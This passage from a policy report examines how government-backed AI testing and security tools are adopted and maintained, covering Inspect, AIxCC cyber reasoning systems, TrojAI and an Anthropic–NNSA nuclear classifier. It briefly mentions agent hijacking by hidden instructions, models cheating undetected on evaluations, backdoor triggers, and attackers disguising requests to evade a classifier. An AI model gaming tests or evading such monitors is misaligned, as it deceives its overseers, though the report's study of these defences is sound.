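
Other apparent evidence that developers use Inspect is much weaker. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports results on AgentHarm and on AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Inspect Evals includes both tests, but xAI could have run them with different software. Inspect Evals also includes tests that came from Google DeepMind, but this doesn't show what DeepMind's engineers run today. *inspect_ai*, a page in an online guide to testing tools, describes Inspect as "used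 by Anthropic, DeepMind, and Google" but offers no evidence.

The package was downloaded about 1.9 million times in one month of 2025, but, as with any download count, it is impossible to tell how many of those downloads came from developers. None of this evidence shows how often staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI run Inspect on a new model, which tests they choose, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. Routine use inside the leading developers is therefore plausible but much less certain than adoption by evaluators, which is well established.

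### Dioptra and Project Moonshot

Two other governments released free testing tools at about the same time. Singapore launched Project Moonshot on 31 May 2024. NIST released a new version of Dioptra that July, after publishing an earlier one in 2022.

The three tools have different audiences. Inspect is for people who write their own tests, including engineers at the companies that train the most capable models. Moonshot is mainly for companies that build products, such as customer service chatbots, on top of language models. It combines ready-made tests with red-teaming, and its web interface lets staff who don't program use it. Dioptra measures how much an attack, such as adding bad examples to the training data, damages a model's performance. NIST promoted it partly to government agencies and smaller businesses that want to check developers' claims.

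A public body or a related non-profit is responsible for each tool. NIST is responsible for Dioptra, and the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, is responsible for Moonshot. AISI shares the work on Inspect with Meridian Labs.

This evidence isn't enough to conclude that Inspect has more users than the other two tools. Apollo and METR publish their methods as part of their work, so they had reason to explain their choice of software, whereas a bank could use Moonshot for years without saying so publicly. A fair comparison would need equally good first-hand evidence about all three tools.

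If evaluators do turn out to use Inspect more widely, one reason could be that it was made for them. AISI's own heavy use of the tool may also matter, because its staff run into the same faults as everyone else. Inspect's flexibility and its quick, expert support could also contribute. The release date is unlikely to be the reason, because the three releases came within about three months of each other and Dioptra had a head start.

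Three cases can't separate these explanations, because the tools differ in several of these ways at once. Apollo's account is more useful than the comparison because Apollo tried the software and then gave its reasons. It suggests that features and good support persuaded one skilled evaluator, but it does not show that the same support would have brought Dioptra or Moonshot a similar following.

### Dependence on one agency's budget

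An agency that maintains a free tool can also cut funding for it, as happened with Inspect Evals in 2025. Arcadia asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but got enough for only 1.2 because AISI's budget was tight and part of the money now had to cover value-added tax.

Arcadia Impact estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet its targets for answering users, such as replying to a bug report within three days, but it expected to have fewer than 45. It warned that without more money, it might have to stop most bug fixes. Arcadia was asking for donations, so it had a reason to emphasize the problem, but it gave specific numbers, and users had already complained about slow replies.

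AISI's contract was worth about £53,000 for three months. At that rate, a year would come to £212,000, well under 1 percent of AISI's budget. Arcadia asked private donors for another $50,000 and got it. One of the donors was Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who directed $10,000 of grant money to the project. He thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

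For a while, a library that two governments used for safety tests depended on a few individuals. AISI probably could have afforded more maintenance, but maintenance competes with new research, and people tend to notice it only when something breaks.

An open licence lets anyone copy the code and keep developing it after its first funder stops, but somebody still has to pay the engineers. Inspect is in a better position than it was in 2024 because Meridian Labs now shares the work, though this helps less if Meridian's money comes mainly from AISI. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains Inspect Evals.

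Maintainers can also reduce the amount of code they have to review. Since 8 May 2026, people who write new tests have kept the code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists it in a register. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) also explains that the library now accepts code changes only from contributors approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and send in the logs. However, these rules make the library more dependent on a small group and may make the quality of new tests less even.

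### Errors that spread to every user

When many organisations use the same test, they also share its mistakes. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a shared library could spread errors across the research community, and that relying too much on one collection could lead everyone to overlook the same abilities.

Errors that don't crash a test are more dangerous than those that do, because they are harder to notice. For example, if a hacking test gives the model a broken tool, the model fails and looks safer than it is. In 2025, users told Arcadia about badly configured tools and about models that had cheated undetected. Tests also depend on other people's software, and an update to it can change how a test works without anyone realising. Some users stopped trusting the library's versions and repeated the checks themselves, which used up much of the time that sharing was meant to save.

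The maintainers check new tests by running leading models on part of each one and comparing the scores with those from the original code. They look into any difference of more than 5 percent. But volunteers often run only 10 to 20 percent of the questions, or as many as $100 will buy. On a sample of 100 questions that a model gets right half the time, chance alone would move the score by more than five percentage points about a quarter of the time. The comparison also can't catch a mistake in the original code, since a faithful copy would repeat it. Abbas and colleagues found that such mistakes were common enough to be an obstacle.

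Even a test that runs correctly can support different conclusions. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) re-examined published results from AgentDojo, in which a lower score means that fewer attacks succeeded. Under the published method, Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 20.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 27.2 percent. A different rule for which runs to count reversed their order, with Gemini 2.0 at 32.0 percent and GPT-4o-mini at 19.7 percent. Claude 3.5 came first under both rules. Qin and Tong considered the second rule open to dispute, but the example shows that developers can run the same test and report results that aren't comparable.

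They also tried to reconstruct published results for 124 tests in Inspect Evals, but couldn't for 110 of them. In most cases, the necessary records were missing or nobody had linked them to the published result. As a result, outsiders often can't check an old score, although the tests themselves aren't necessarily faulty and most of the 110 can still run on a new model. Developers could largely solve this problem by publishing the full Inspect log with each result and stating exactly how they calculated the score.

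Shared and private tests both have errors, but more people look for the errors in shared tests. Once somebody reports a fault in Inspect Evals, the maintainers can fix it for everyone. This works only if the maintainers have time and users install the new version, so the risk of shared errors depends partly on the maintenance budget. Users should record which version they ran, because scores from before and after a correction may not be comparable.

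### Training on published tests

AI developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published tests and their answers. Suppose a model would score 50 percent on a test without having seen it, but it has memorised 40 percent of the answers. It gets those right and half of the remaining 60 percent, so it scores 70 percent. Nobody could use the score alone to distinguish it from a more capable model that had never seen the test.

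The safety risk of a model training on a published test depends on what the test measures. Memorised answers to a hacking test make a model look more dangerous than it is, which may cause unnecessary alarm but is unlikely to hide a threat. But if a developer trains its model, deliberately or by accident, to refuse the harmful requests in a published test, the model could look safer than it is, because it might still help somebody who worded a request differently.

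Tools such as *BenchMarker* can look for signs that a test has leaked into training data. Testers can also write new questions regularly, or generate different ones for each run, though both take work.

The most effective protection is to publish the software and keep the questions private. Inspect makes this easy because the dataset is a separate component. AISI can publish its code while withholding its most sensitive questions, and developers can withhold theirs too. NIST also tests on held-back data. But Abbas and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to give outside testers access to private questions without risking a leak. Public tests are still useful for research, for checking that a new system works and for roughly comparing models, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is safe to release.

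## Open release after a competition or research programme ends

Software from a competition or research programme often has no owner like AISI to maintain it once the funding ends. The best-documented case is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from August 2023 to August 2025, joined in March 2024 by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which use AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software, such as PDF tools and network programs. An AI developer could use one to search for flaws in the open-source code its products depend on, but not to test its AI models for problems such as dangerous answers.

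### How the competition worked

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set out $29.5 million in prizes. Up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each at the start. The top seven teams in the semifinal would get $2 million each, and the top three in the final would get $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Forty-two teams entered the competition, and seven reached the final.

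For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C or Java. One was Wireshark, which engineers use to inspect network traffic. The systems had to search a whole program in some tasks and only a set of changes in others, as maintainers might before accepting new code.

If a flaw made a program crash when it opened a file with a very long name, a system could first submit a file that caused the crash, to prove the flaw was real, and then a patch that had to stop the crash without breaking anything else. The proof was worth up to 2 points and the patch up to 6, and each lost half its value if submitted at the last minute. Correctly grouping the findings about each flaw added up to 7 more points, while grouping them incorrectly could subtract as many.

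According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition's records and all seven finalists' code, the organisers based these points on how much of a maintainer's time each submission would save or waste. A system also lost 6 percent of its points on a task if half its submissions were wrong, and 13 percent if 60 percent were wrong.

The final lasted about 143 hours, and the systems ran without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on commercial language models.

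### What the systems achieved

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore patched 80 percent of the flaws they found and 68 percent of all those planted, though the announcement mistakenly gives 68 percent as the share of found flaws that were patched. The teams spent an average of about $152 per task.

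The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The security firm Ada Logics, which checked the findings before anyone told the maintainers, reproduced 27 issues. But Woeste explains in *Hack to the Future* that some of them didn't count as security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect errors of any type when the software processes a document, so they don't treat such errors as flaws.

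Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a small New York security company, came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in reliability. Two strong rivals stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark's compiled test programs filled about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered. A system that reliably applied fairly basic techniques could have finished in the top three.

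The competition rewarded teams for building systems that could keep running through six days of heavy work in a large cloud. That was a reasonable test, but a maintainer with one computer and a small budget needs a tool that works within those limits.

Passing the automatic checks also didn't guarantee a good patch. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to a simpler patching agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Experts judged 38 percent of Claude Code's patches and 46 percent of the simpler agent's to be wrong, even though all of them had passed every automatic check. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The two highest-scoring competition systems did better, with 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong, but a maintainer would still have to read every patch.

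### What the teams had to publish

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists adoption by open-source projects among the aims of the final, along with producing at least one application for real-world use.

DARPA pursued this goal mainly through an open-source requirement. Every finalist had to release both its semifinal and final systems within two weeks of the final, under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The requirement covered the code and any AI models the team had made for the competition. If a team didn't comply, DARPA could disqualify it or release the system itself. The requirement did not cover software the team already owned before the competition or commercial products its system relied on.

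The teams released their systems as the rule required. Four did so on the day DARPA announced the winners, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven systems, along with the challenges and the scoring software. But the open-source section of the rules did not require teams to maintain their systems or show that anyone could run them outside the competition.

DARPA and ARPA-H also announced $1.4 million in extra prizes for teams that integrated their technology into real software for critical infrastructure. That software could include hospital systems, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The sum was less than 5 percent of the $29.5 million in planned prizes. ARPA-H had separately committed $20 million to the competition, partly to help teams put their technology to use, but did not say how much was for that purpose.

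### Why outsiders couldn't use the systems

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) is a study of all seven released systems, published seven months after the final. It concluded that the systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams" and identified three barriers.

The first was that every team had written its own software for tracking its spending on language models, choosing which model to use and testing patches. This duplication wasted effort during the competition and multiplied the work afterwards. When an AI company changes how programs connect to its models, somebody has to update each of the seven systems separately.

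The second barrier was dependence on a cloud environment that no longer exists. The organisers had given each team its own machines on Azure, and shut them down after the final. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage (about 46,000 gigabytes). It also requested more machines directly from Azure as it ran, so an outsider couldn't run it just by copying the code to another computer.

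The third was that nobody could separate the systems into their components. One team might have the best way of finding flaws and another the best way of fixing them, but combining the two would mean rewriting one team's technique inside the other's system. This also kept researchers from measuring which technique had earned a team its points.

Four of the seven teams had made it possible to run their systems locally:

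| Team and system | Final score | Running it on one machine, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | 392.8 | Not possible |
| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | 219.4 | Separate version |
| Theori, RoboDuck | 210.7 | Separate version |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | Separate version |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 135.9 | Instructions |
| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | 105.0 | Not possible |
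| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | 9.6 | Not possible |

From the start, Trail of Bits offered an open-source version of Buttercup for an ordinary laptop, with AI spending cut to what a single project could afford (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025). The judgement that all seven systems were largely unusable was therefore too harsh. When Chin and colleagues presented a revised version of the study in August 2026, they applied that judgement only to "the majority".

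The researchers also have an interest in the findings. They include members of Team Atlanta, and they were introducing their own software as the solution to the problem they described. But they were at least as critical of their own system as of anyone else's, and the code is public, so others can check their findings.

A local version can still go out of date. In the talk *OSS-CRS*, Chin (2026) described the released systems as "largely unmaintained". Of the seven, two were archived, three showed no activity and two were active. Most of the teams had probably moved on to other work, since they were students, academics and companies whose prize money did not depend on maintaining the systems.

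The low cost per task, $152, made the systems look easier to adopt than they were. Andrew Carney, who managed the competition for DARPA, told OpenSSF that he had expected any technical success to be expensive, and that the systems' efficiency was one of his biggest surprises. But the figure covers only the computing and AI used on one task, not the engineers who kept each system running. An outsider would need similar expertise before completing the first task.

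### The repair

OSS-CRS, developed by Chin and colleagues, is a common framework for running cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary machine. A user supplies a program to examine and one settings file, which lists the systems to run and how much computing and money each may use. Three commands then prepare the systems, build the program and start the search.

The framework addresses each barrier. It handles model spending, patch testing and similar tasks for all the systems, so the teams no longer need their own versions. It runs without Azure. The systems exchange results in the same format, so one can look for flaws while another writes the patches.

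It also works with any program already set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for testing open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. More than 1,000 projects are already set up. Others have to do the setup first, which can take considerable work.

To test the framework, the team moved three of Atlantis's flaw-finding components into it. One took about one working day, another about three and the last more than four. They left out some secondary parts, including one that had contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results. Eight or nine days is very little work compared with a two-year competition, but it excludes the work of building the framework. An outsider would also have needed much longer, because the engineers already knew Atlantis.

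The components then ran on a single machine, with limits of 24 hours and $50 of language model use per program. They found 10 previously unknown bugs, 3 of high severity, in 8 projects. When the study came out, maintainers had fixed 3 of the bugs, confirmed 1 and not yet responded to the other 6. The August version reports 7 bugs, 1 of high severity, in 6 projects, so the earlier total is best treated as provisional. Either result shows that the techniques work outside the competition's cloud.

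By August the team had also moved components from every finalist's system into the framework. In the spring, OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* still listed parts of Buttercup and BugBuster as planned. Much of what the other six teams built remains outside the framework, however.

In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, agreed to host OSS-CRS. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) presents OpenSSF as a neutral place where people from different organisations can improve the software together. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain and has accepted a third tool. It runs a group in which the former competitors compare their methods and discuss how maintainers have responded.

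Hosting solves only part of the maintenance problem. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* lists mentorship, regular meetings and publicity among the benefits for OSS-CRS, but not money for engineers. A Georgia Tech laboratory still leads development, so the framework could face the same difficulty as the original systems if the laboratory loses interest or funding.

### Who uses the systems now

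Three of the teams have gone on to find many more bugs:

| Team | Bugs found since the competition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 62 in 26 projects | Maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | Maintainers fixed 9 and confirmed another 8 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in or around the Linux kernel and 10 in other software | Not stated |

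These figures come from Woeste, who works for a non-profit that helped to handle the competition's findings. They are good evidence that the systems are useful, because in many cases a maintainer with no stake in the competition agreed that the bug was real. They are weaker evidence of adoption, because the systems' builders were running them, not the maintainers of projects such as PHP.

The extra prize money may have encouraged this pattern. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Diecks said that DARPA was paying further rewards to teams that used their systems on real projects and showed that they worked. A team can earn one without persuading anyone else to install its software.

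Maintainers also have reasons to be cautious. The curl project ended its bug bounty programme after people flooded it with unconfirmed findings written by AI. Some maintainers found it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself by submitting a patch directly. The teams' own group suggested reporting the problem first, with evidence, and attaching a patch for the maintainers to consider.

Wrong patches are still common. The OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches and judged 20 to 40 percent to be wrong even though they passed the automatic tests. Combining several systems and choosing the most promising patch helps, but people still need to check the result.

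Hiring has been the clearest route into industry. Several members of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft, where they helped build a flaw-finding system code-named MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits lessons from the competition, especially how much engineering it takes to make language models do professional security work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a later trial in which MDASH's thousands of raw findings yielded 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

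Microsoft does not claim to have reused Atlantis's code, so this is a transfer of knowledge and people. Much the same happened with PathScan, a Los Alamos tool, when one of its inventors also went to Microsoft. A funder might reasonably count the Atlantis transfer as a success, but it gives the public less than open software does because Microsoft decides who can use MDASH.

Commercial AI has meanwhile become much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered open-source projects free, regular scans. It reported that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Anthropic had collected more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had been able to check only about 6,000.

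Free scans make the original competition systems less valuable, since a maintainer who can get a scan has little reason to install a system. The common framework may last longer because its registry already includes components built around coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub, and users can switch to a newer model by changing the settings. The framework also handles confirming flaws and testing patches, which is the work now in shortest supply.

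### Two programmes on attacks against AI models

Two other American research programmes dealt with AI models themselves. DARPA's GARD programme funded defences against inputs designed to fool a model, such as a printed pattern that stops a vision system from noticing a person. It released Armory, a platform that lets researchers compare defences by running the same attacks against each one. The defence contractor Two Six Technologies built Armory, taking many of the attacks from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

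IBM had published the toolbox in 2018, before GARD began, and developed it further with DARPA's support. In 2020 it gave the toolbox to the Linux Foundation's AI group. So the toolbox had a host organisation, and a company with its own use for it, well before the public funding ended. Armory was more closely tied to GARD's own experiments, and it is less clear who has a lasting reason to maintain it.

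The toolbox has also had documented use in industry. In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a program its red team used to attack AI systems. Counterfit drew on the toolbox for many of its attacks. But when the team began testing generative AI, it found that Counterfit no longer met its needs and wrote a new tool, PyRIT.

Neither the toolbox nor Armory is a natural choice for red-teaming today's large language models. Most of the toolbox's attacks make small changes to an input, such as an image, until the model picks the wrong label. Someone attacking a chatbot usually rewords a request, and then has to judge whether a long written answer is harmful. The toolbox is still useful for systems that recognise images or sounds.

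IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for hidden backdoors in AI models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. For example, it might recognise every stop sign except those with a small yellow sticker. NIST gave research teams collections of models and tested whether they could tell which ones had been tampered with. It published many of these models and a ranking of the detectors, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory released software for creating more such models.

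It makes sense for a programme to leave test models behind, because they need much less upkeep than working software. NIST can keep them available at little cost, and researchers can still use them years later to compare new detectors with old ones. The detectors are mostly research code and depend on the teams that wrote them.

TrojAI began with small image classifiers, but it fits current AI somewhat better than GARD does because its later rounds included large language models. There is little public evidence that leading developers use its detectors. A company that trains its own model may see less need for a detector than one that downloads someone else's. A detector that works on backdoors planted by testers may also miss kinds the testers didn't think of.

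### What a funder could require at the start

A funder can prevent many of these problems cheaply by setting requirements before the work begins. The most useful requirement would be that, before a team receives its full prize, engineers who have never worked on its system must be able to install it on an ordinary machine and run it on an unfamiliar program, all within a set budget. Atlantis would have failed this test in August 2025, while Buttercup's laptop version might well have passed.

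The funder could hold back some of the prize money until each team has made a local version. A tenth of the $22.5 million in semifinal and final prizes would have been $2.25 million, or about $320,000 for each of the seven finalists. That should have been enough to persuade most of them, given how quickly Team Atlanta later moved its main components.

A common interface would also have helped. DARPA provided one for sending tasks to the systems and collecting their results, but each team had to build most of the software behind it. The organisers could have supplied shared software for tracking spending and testing patches, and required each system to keep finding flaws separate from writing patches. But a standard chosen too early can rule out good ideas, and the organisers deliberately gave teams more freedom in the final after a restrictive semifinal. A fair compromise would be to standardise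 how the parts connect and let each team decide how each part works.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a category for systems that run on limited resources. They also think future organisers should work with open-source maintainers to plan how the systems will get into real use. Both are good ideas, and a limited-resources category might have changed the ranking considerably, since managing a large cloud well would not have been an advantage.

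The funder should also choose a host before the competition or programme ends. OpenSSF advised the organisers throughout the competition but could not deal with the teams, because doing so might have made the competition unfair. It had to introduce itself to all seven teams afterwards, and about eight months passed between the final and its decision to host OSS-CRS. The organisers could have agreed hosting terms in advance without revealing any team's design.

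The $1.4 million for integration could instead have funded roughly five years of maintenance at the rate AISI paid for Inspect Evals. Cyber reasoning systems are more complicated, so the money might not have lasted as long, but it would still have covered much of the work of maintaining one shared framework. It would have achieved much less if it were divided among seven separate systems.

A competition produces several answers to the same problem, and most will become less useful once a winner emerges or commercial AI catches up, so funders shouldn't try to maintain them all. It makes more sense to choose one or two tools that outsiders have already managed to run, pay a named maintainer for a couple of years, and renew the funding only if people outside the original team are using them. Funders can archive the rest with their test data. Team Atlanta has already used the competition's challenges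 to build CRSBench, a benchmark for comparing new systems, which may well stay useful after the systems that first attempted those challenges stop working.

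## Joint development by an agency and a developer

In joint development, the AI developer that will use a tool helps build it, so the tool has at least one likely user from the start. This route suits tools that neither the agency nor the developer could make alone because each has something essential that it can't simply hand over.

The clearest example is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA announced in August 2025. The NNSA's specialists have the secret knowledge needed to tell which questions would help somebody build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic has the engineers, the model (Claude) and the users' conversations, which it has to keep private. Working alone, Anthropic would have had to guess which technical details matter. It might have flagged a student's questions about reactors and missed an innocent-looking question that only a weapon designer would ask. The NNSA could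 have written a list of warning signs, but it could not have applied them to conversations with Claude.

Most evaluation software doesn't need this arrangement. AISI could write Inspect without secret knowledge or access to anyone's users.

### What earlier joint projects achieved

Most of the evidence about joint development comes from CRADAs, which became common in the 1990s. Mowery reported in *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators* that the number of active CRADAs rose from 34 in 1987 to 3,688 in 1996. The Department of Energy spent about $1.4 billion on its share of the work between 1993 and 1999. Mowery found very little systematic evidence of what CRADAs achieved. GAO (1994) published case studies, but it had agreed with a senator's office to choose ones that highlighted the benefits, so they can't show how often CRADAs fail.

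*Improving the Effectiveness of Public-Private Research-and-Development Collaboration* (Ham and Mowery, 1998) looked more closely at five CRADAs at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each involved a single company, and the budgets ranged from under $1 million to over $20 million. Ham and Mowery interviewed project staff at both the laboratory and the companies.

Many of the projects started late because most of the laboratory's teams had to wait a long time for the Department of Energy's final approval. Some researchers agreed informally on what to do and then did nothing for months, during which the goals changed considerably. Several projects also ended too abruptly. The money often ran out as soon as a prototype worked, just when the company needed help turning it into a product. Some laboratory staff kept helping without a budget.

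Mowery's *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that negotiations over patents also caused delays, although most of the companies weren't particularly interested in patenting the results. The companies that gained most had invested heavily in the relationship, for instance by sending staff to work at the laboratory. Small projects struggled to get senior engineers' time. One small company's technical weaknesses led to unrealistic goals and a product that failed commercially.

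Ham and Mowery concluded that CRADAs worked best when they drew on a laboratory's historic mission, and less well for civilian technologies that had little to do with it. This suggests that a weapons laboratory is better placed to co-develop AI tools built on weapons knowledge than general testing software. But five cases from one laboratory can't establish a rule, and the department later changed some of the policies that had caused problems.

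Adams, Chiang and Jensen (2003), in *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research*, studied a much larger sample of 220 industrial laboratories, owned by 115 firms in chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and motor vehicles. They asked research managers how important various links with federal laboratories were. Where managers rated CRADAs as important, the industrial laboratories patented more, spent more of their companies' own money on research and devoted more resources to their federal partners. CRADAs had a stronger effect than any other link. Adams and his co-authors suggest that this is because a CRADA requires effort from both sides.

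That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. Mowery pointed out that an earlier version measured managers' opinions of CRADAs, but not how many they had signed, what these cost or how many failed. A manager whose only CRADA went badly would probably not call CRADAs important, so the laboratories that rated them important may mostly be the ones where they succeeded. Firms that are already good at research may also patent more and benefit more from a federal partner. The sample included only publicly traded companies in four industries, none of which was software.

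Mowery also describes a less favourable study by Bozeman and Crow, who examined more than 330 joint projects and other dealings between companies and 27 large federal laboratories. CRADAs were considerably less likely than the other arrangements to lead to a commercial product. Bozeman and Crow suspected that political pressure to sign more CRADAs had produced many projects with poor prospects. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because a project can produce patents without leading to a commercial product. Neither study measured whether companies were still using the results years later.

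A very large CRADA that began in 1997 avoided some of the problems at Livermore. Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a company to work with three national laboratories on a new way of printing computer chips, using extreme ultraviolet light. The budget was $250 million over three years. The chip makers paid all the operating costs and set the research agenda, so the laboratories had no federal matching money to seek and had to solve the problems their customers cared about. The companies could also afford to post staff to the laboratories and hold frequent meetings.

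The leading AI developers are rich enough to do the same. But Mowery saw a risk in the terms that gave the chip makers two years of exclusive access to the finished equipment. He thought competitors might choose a different technology rather than wait, which would leave the equipment's manufacturers with fewer customers. If a few AI developers paid for a security tool and kept it to themselves for two years, their rivals might also choose something else, and the tool might be out of date by the time they could get it.

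### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

The two sides had worked together for more than a year before they announced the classifier. Anthropic describes the arrangement as a partnership and doesn't mention a CRADA. The work went through five steps:

1. From April 2024, the NNSA assessed Claude for nuclear risks. Its staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's models in a secure environment.
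2. Drawing on that experience, the NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email.
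4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.
5. Anthropic put the classifier to work on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

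The second and fourth steps solved the problem of secrecy. The indicators describe what a suspicious conversation looks like without revealing how weapons work, and because the test prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to show the government any users' conversations. According to Anthropic, working around these limits on what a security agency and a private company could share was harder than the technical work.

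The project also fits the pattern that Ham and Mowery found at Livermore. It drew on knowledge central to the NNSA's mission, and Anthropic had plenty of engineers who could use what the agency gave it. Anthropic built the classifier for its own systems, which avoided an awkward handover of a prototype. But the project took more than a year, which is a long time in AI. A second developer could presumably move faster if the NNSA were willing to reuse its indicators.

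### What the test results can show

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2 percent, and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures are easy to misread. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2 percent as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, and Axios later corrected the story.

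The text of Anthropic's post gives percentages and mentions "hundreds" of prompts, without exact counts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. The percentages are enough to estimate the share of benign prompts. The classifier's only mistakes were the harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of harmful ones. So harmful prompts were 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73 percent, of the test, and benign prompts were about 27 percent. In a test of 300 prompts, that would be about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and 80 benign ones.

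Eighty benign conversations are a small sample from which to conclude that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of conversations like those in the test would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). At 95 percent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with an actual false alarm rate of zero to about 3.7 percent.

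That range matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose Claude's users have a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 harmful ones (these numbers are invented). The classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones. At a false alarm rate of 3.7 percent, it would also flag 37,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 390 would be correct. At 0.1 percent, it would flag 1,000 harmless conversations, and about one flag in 12 would be correct. Reviewers could probably handle the second workload but not the first. To show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.1 percent, Anthropic would need to run about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

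Overall accuracy is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. The same classifier would score 99.5 percent on a test where only a tenth of the prompts were harmful, and a classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 73 percent on this test.

The detection rate is statistically more certain. Based on about 220 harmful prompts, the true rate for prompts of that kind probably lies between 91 and 97 percent. It is less clear whether real attackers write such prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clear examples, whereas someone trying to avoid detection would disguise the request or spread it over several conversations. Anthropic also kept refining the classifier between rounds of testing, and it doesn't say whether the final figures came from prompts it hadn't used for that refinement. If it reused prompts,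 the figures may be somewhat too high.

None of this makes the test worthless. Anthropic called it preliminary, and it was good enough to justify trying the classifier on real traffic.

### What happened on real conversations

False alarms appeared after deployment. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that they were about current events.

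This arrangement is sensible because the classifier can check a lot of text quickly, and the slower review only has to handle what the classifier flags. But the review can't catch a harmful conversation that the classifier missed, and it could wrongly clear one that the classifier flagged. Anthropic hasn't published error rates for the two steps combined.

The classifier also caught some deliberately suspicious prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration because nobody chose the prompts to suit the classifier. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red team sent or how many the classifier missed, and the team wouldn't have been trying to evade a classifier it didn't know about.

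By August 2025 Anthropic had at least come close to adopting the classifier. The company was running it on some real traffic but still described it as experimental.

### Whether other developers use it

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined the forum later. Anthropic wrote in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it hoped the project would be a "blueprint" for any developer to build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

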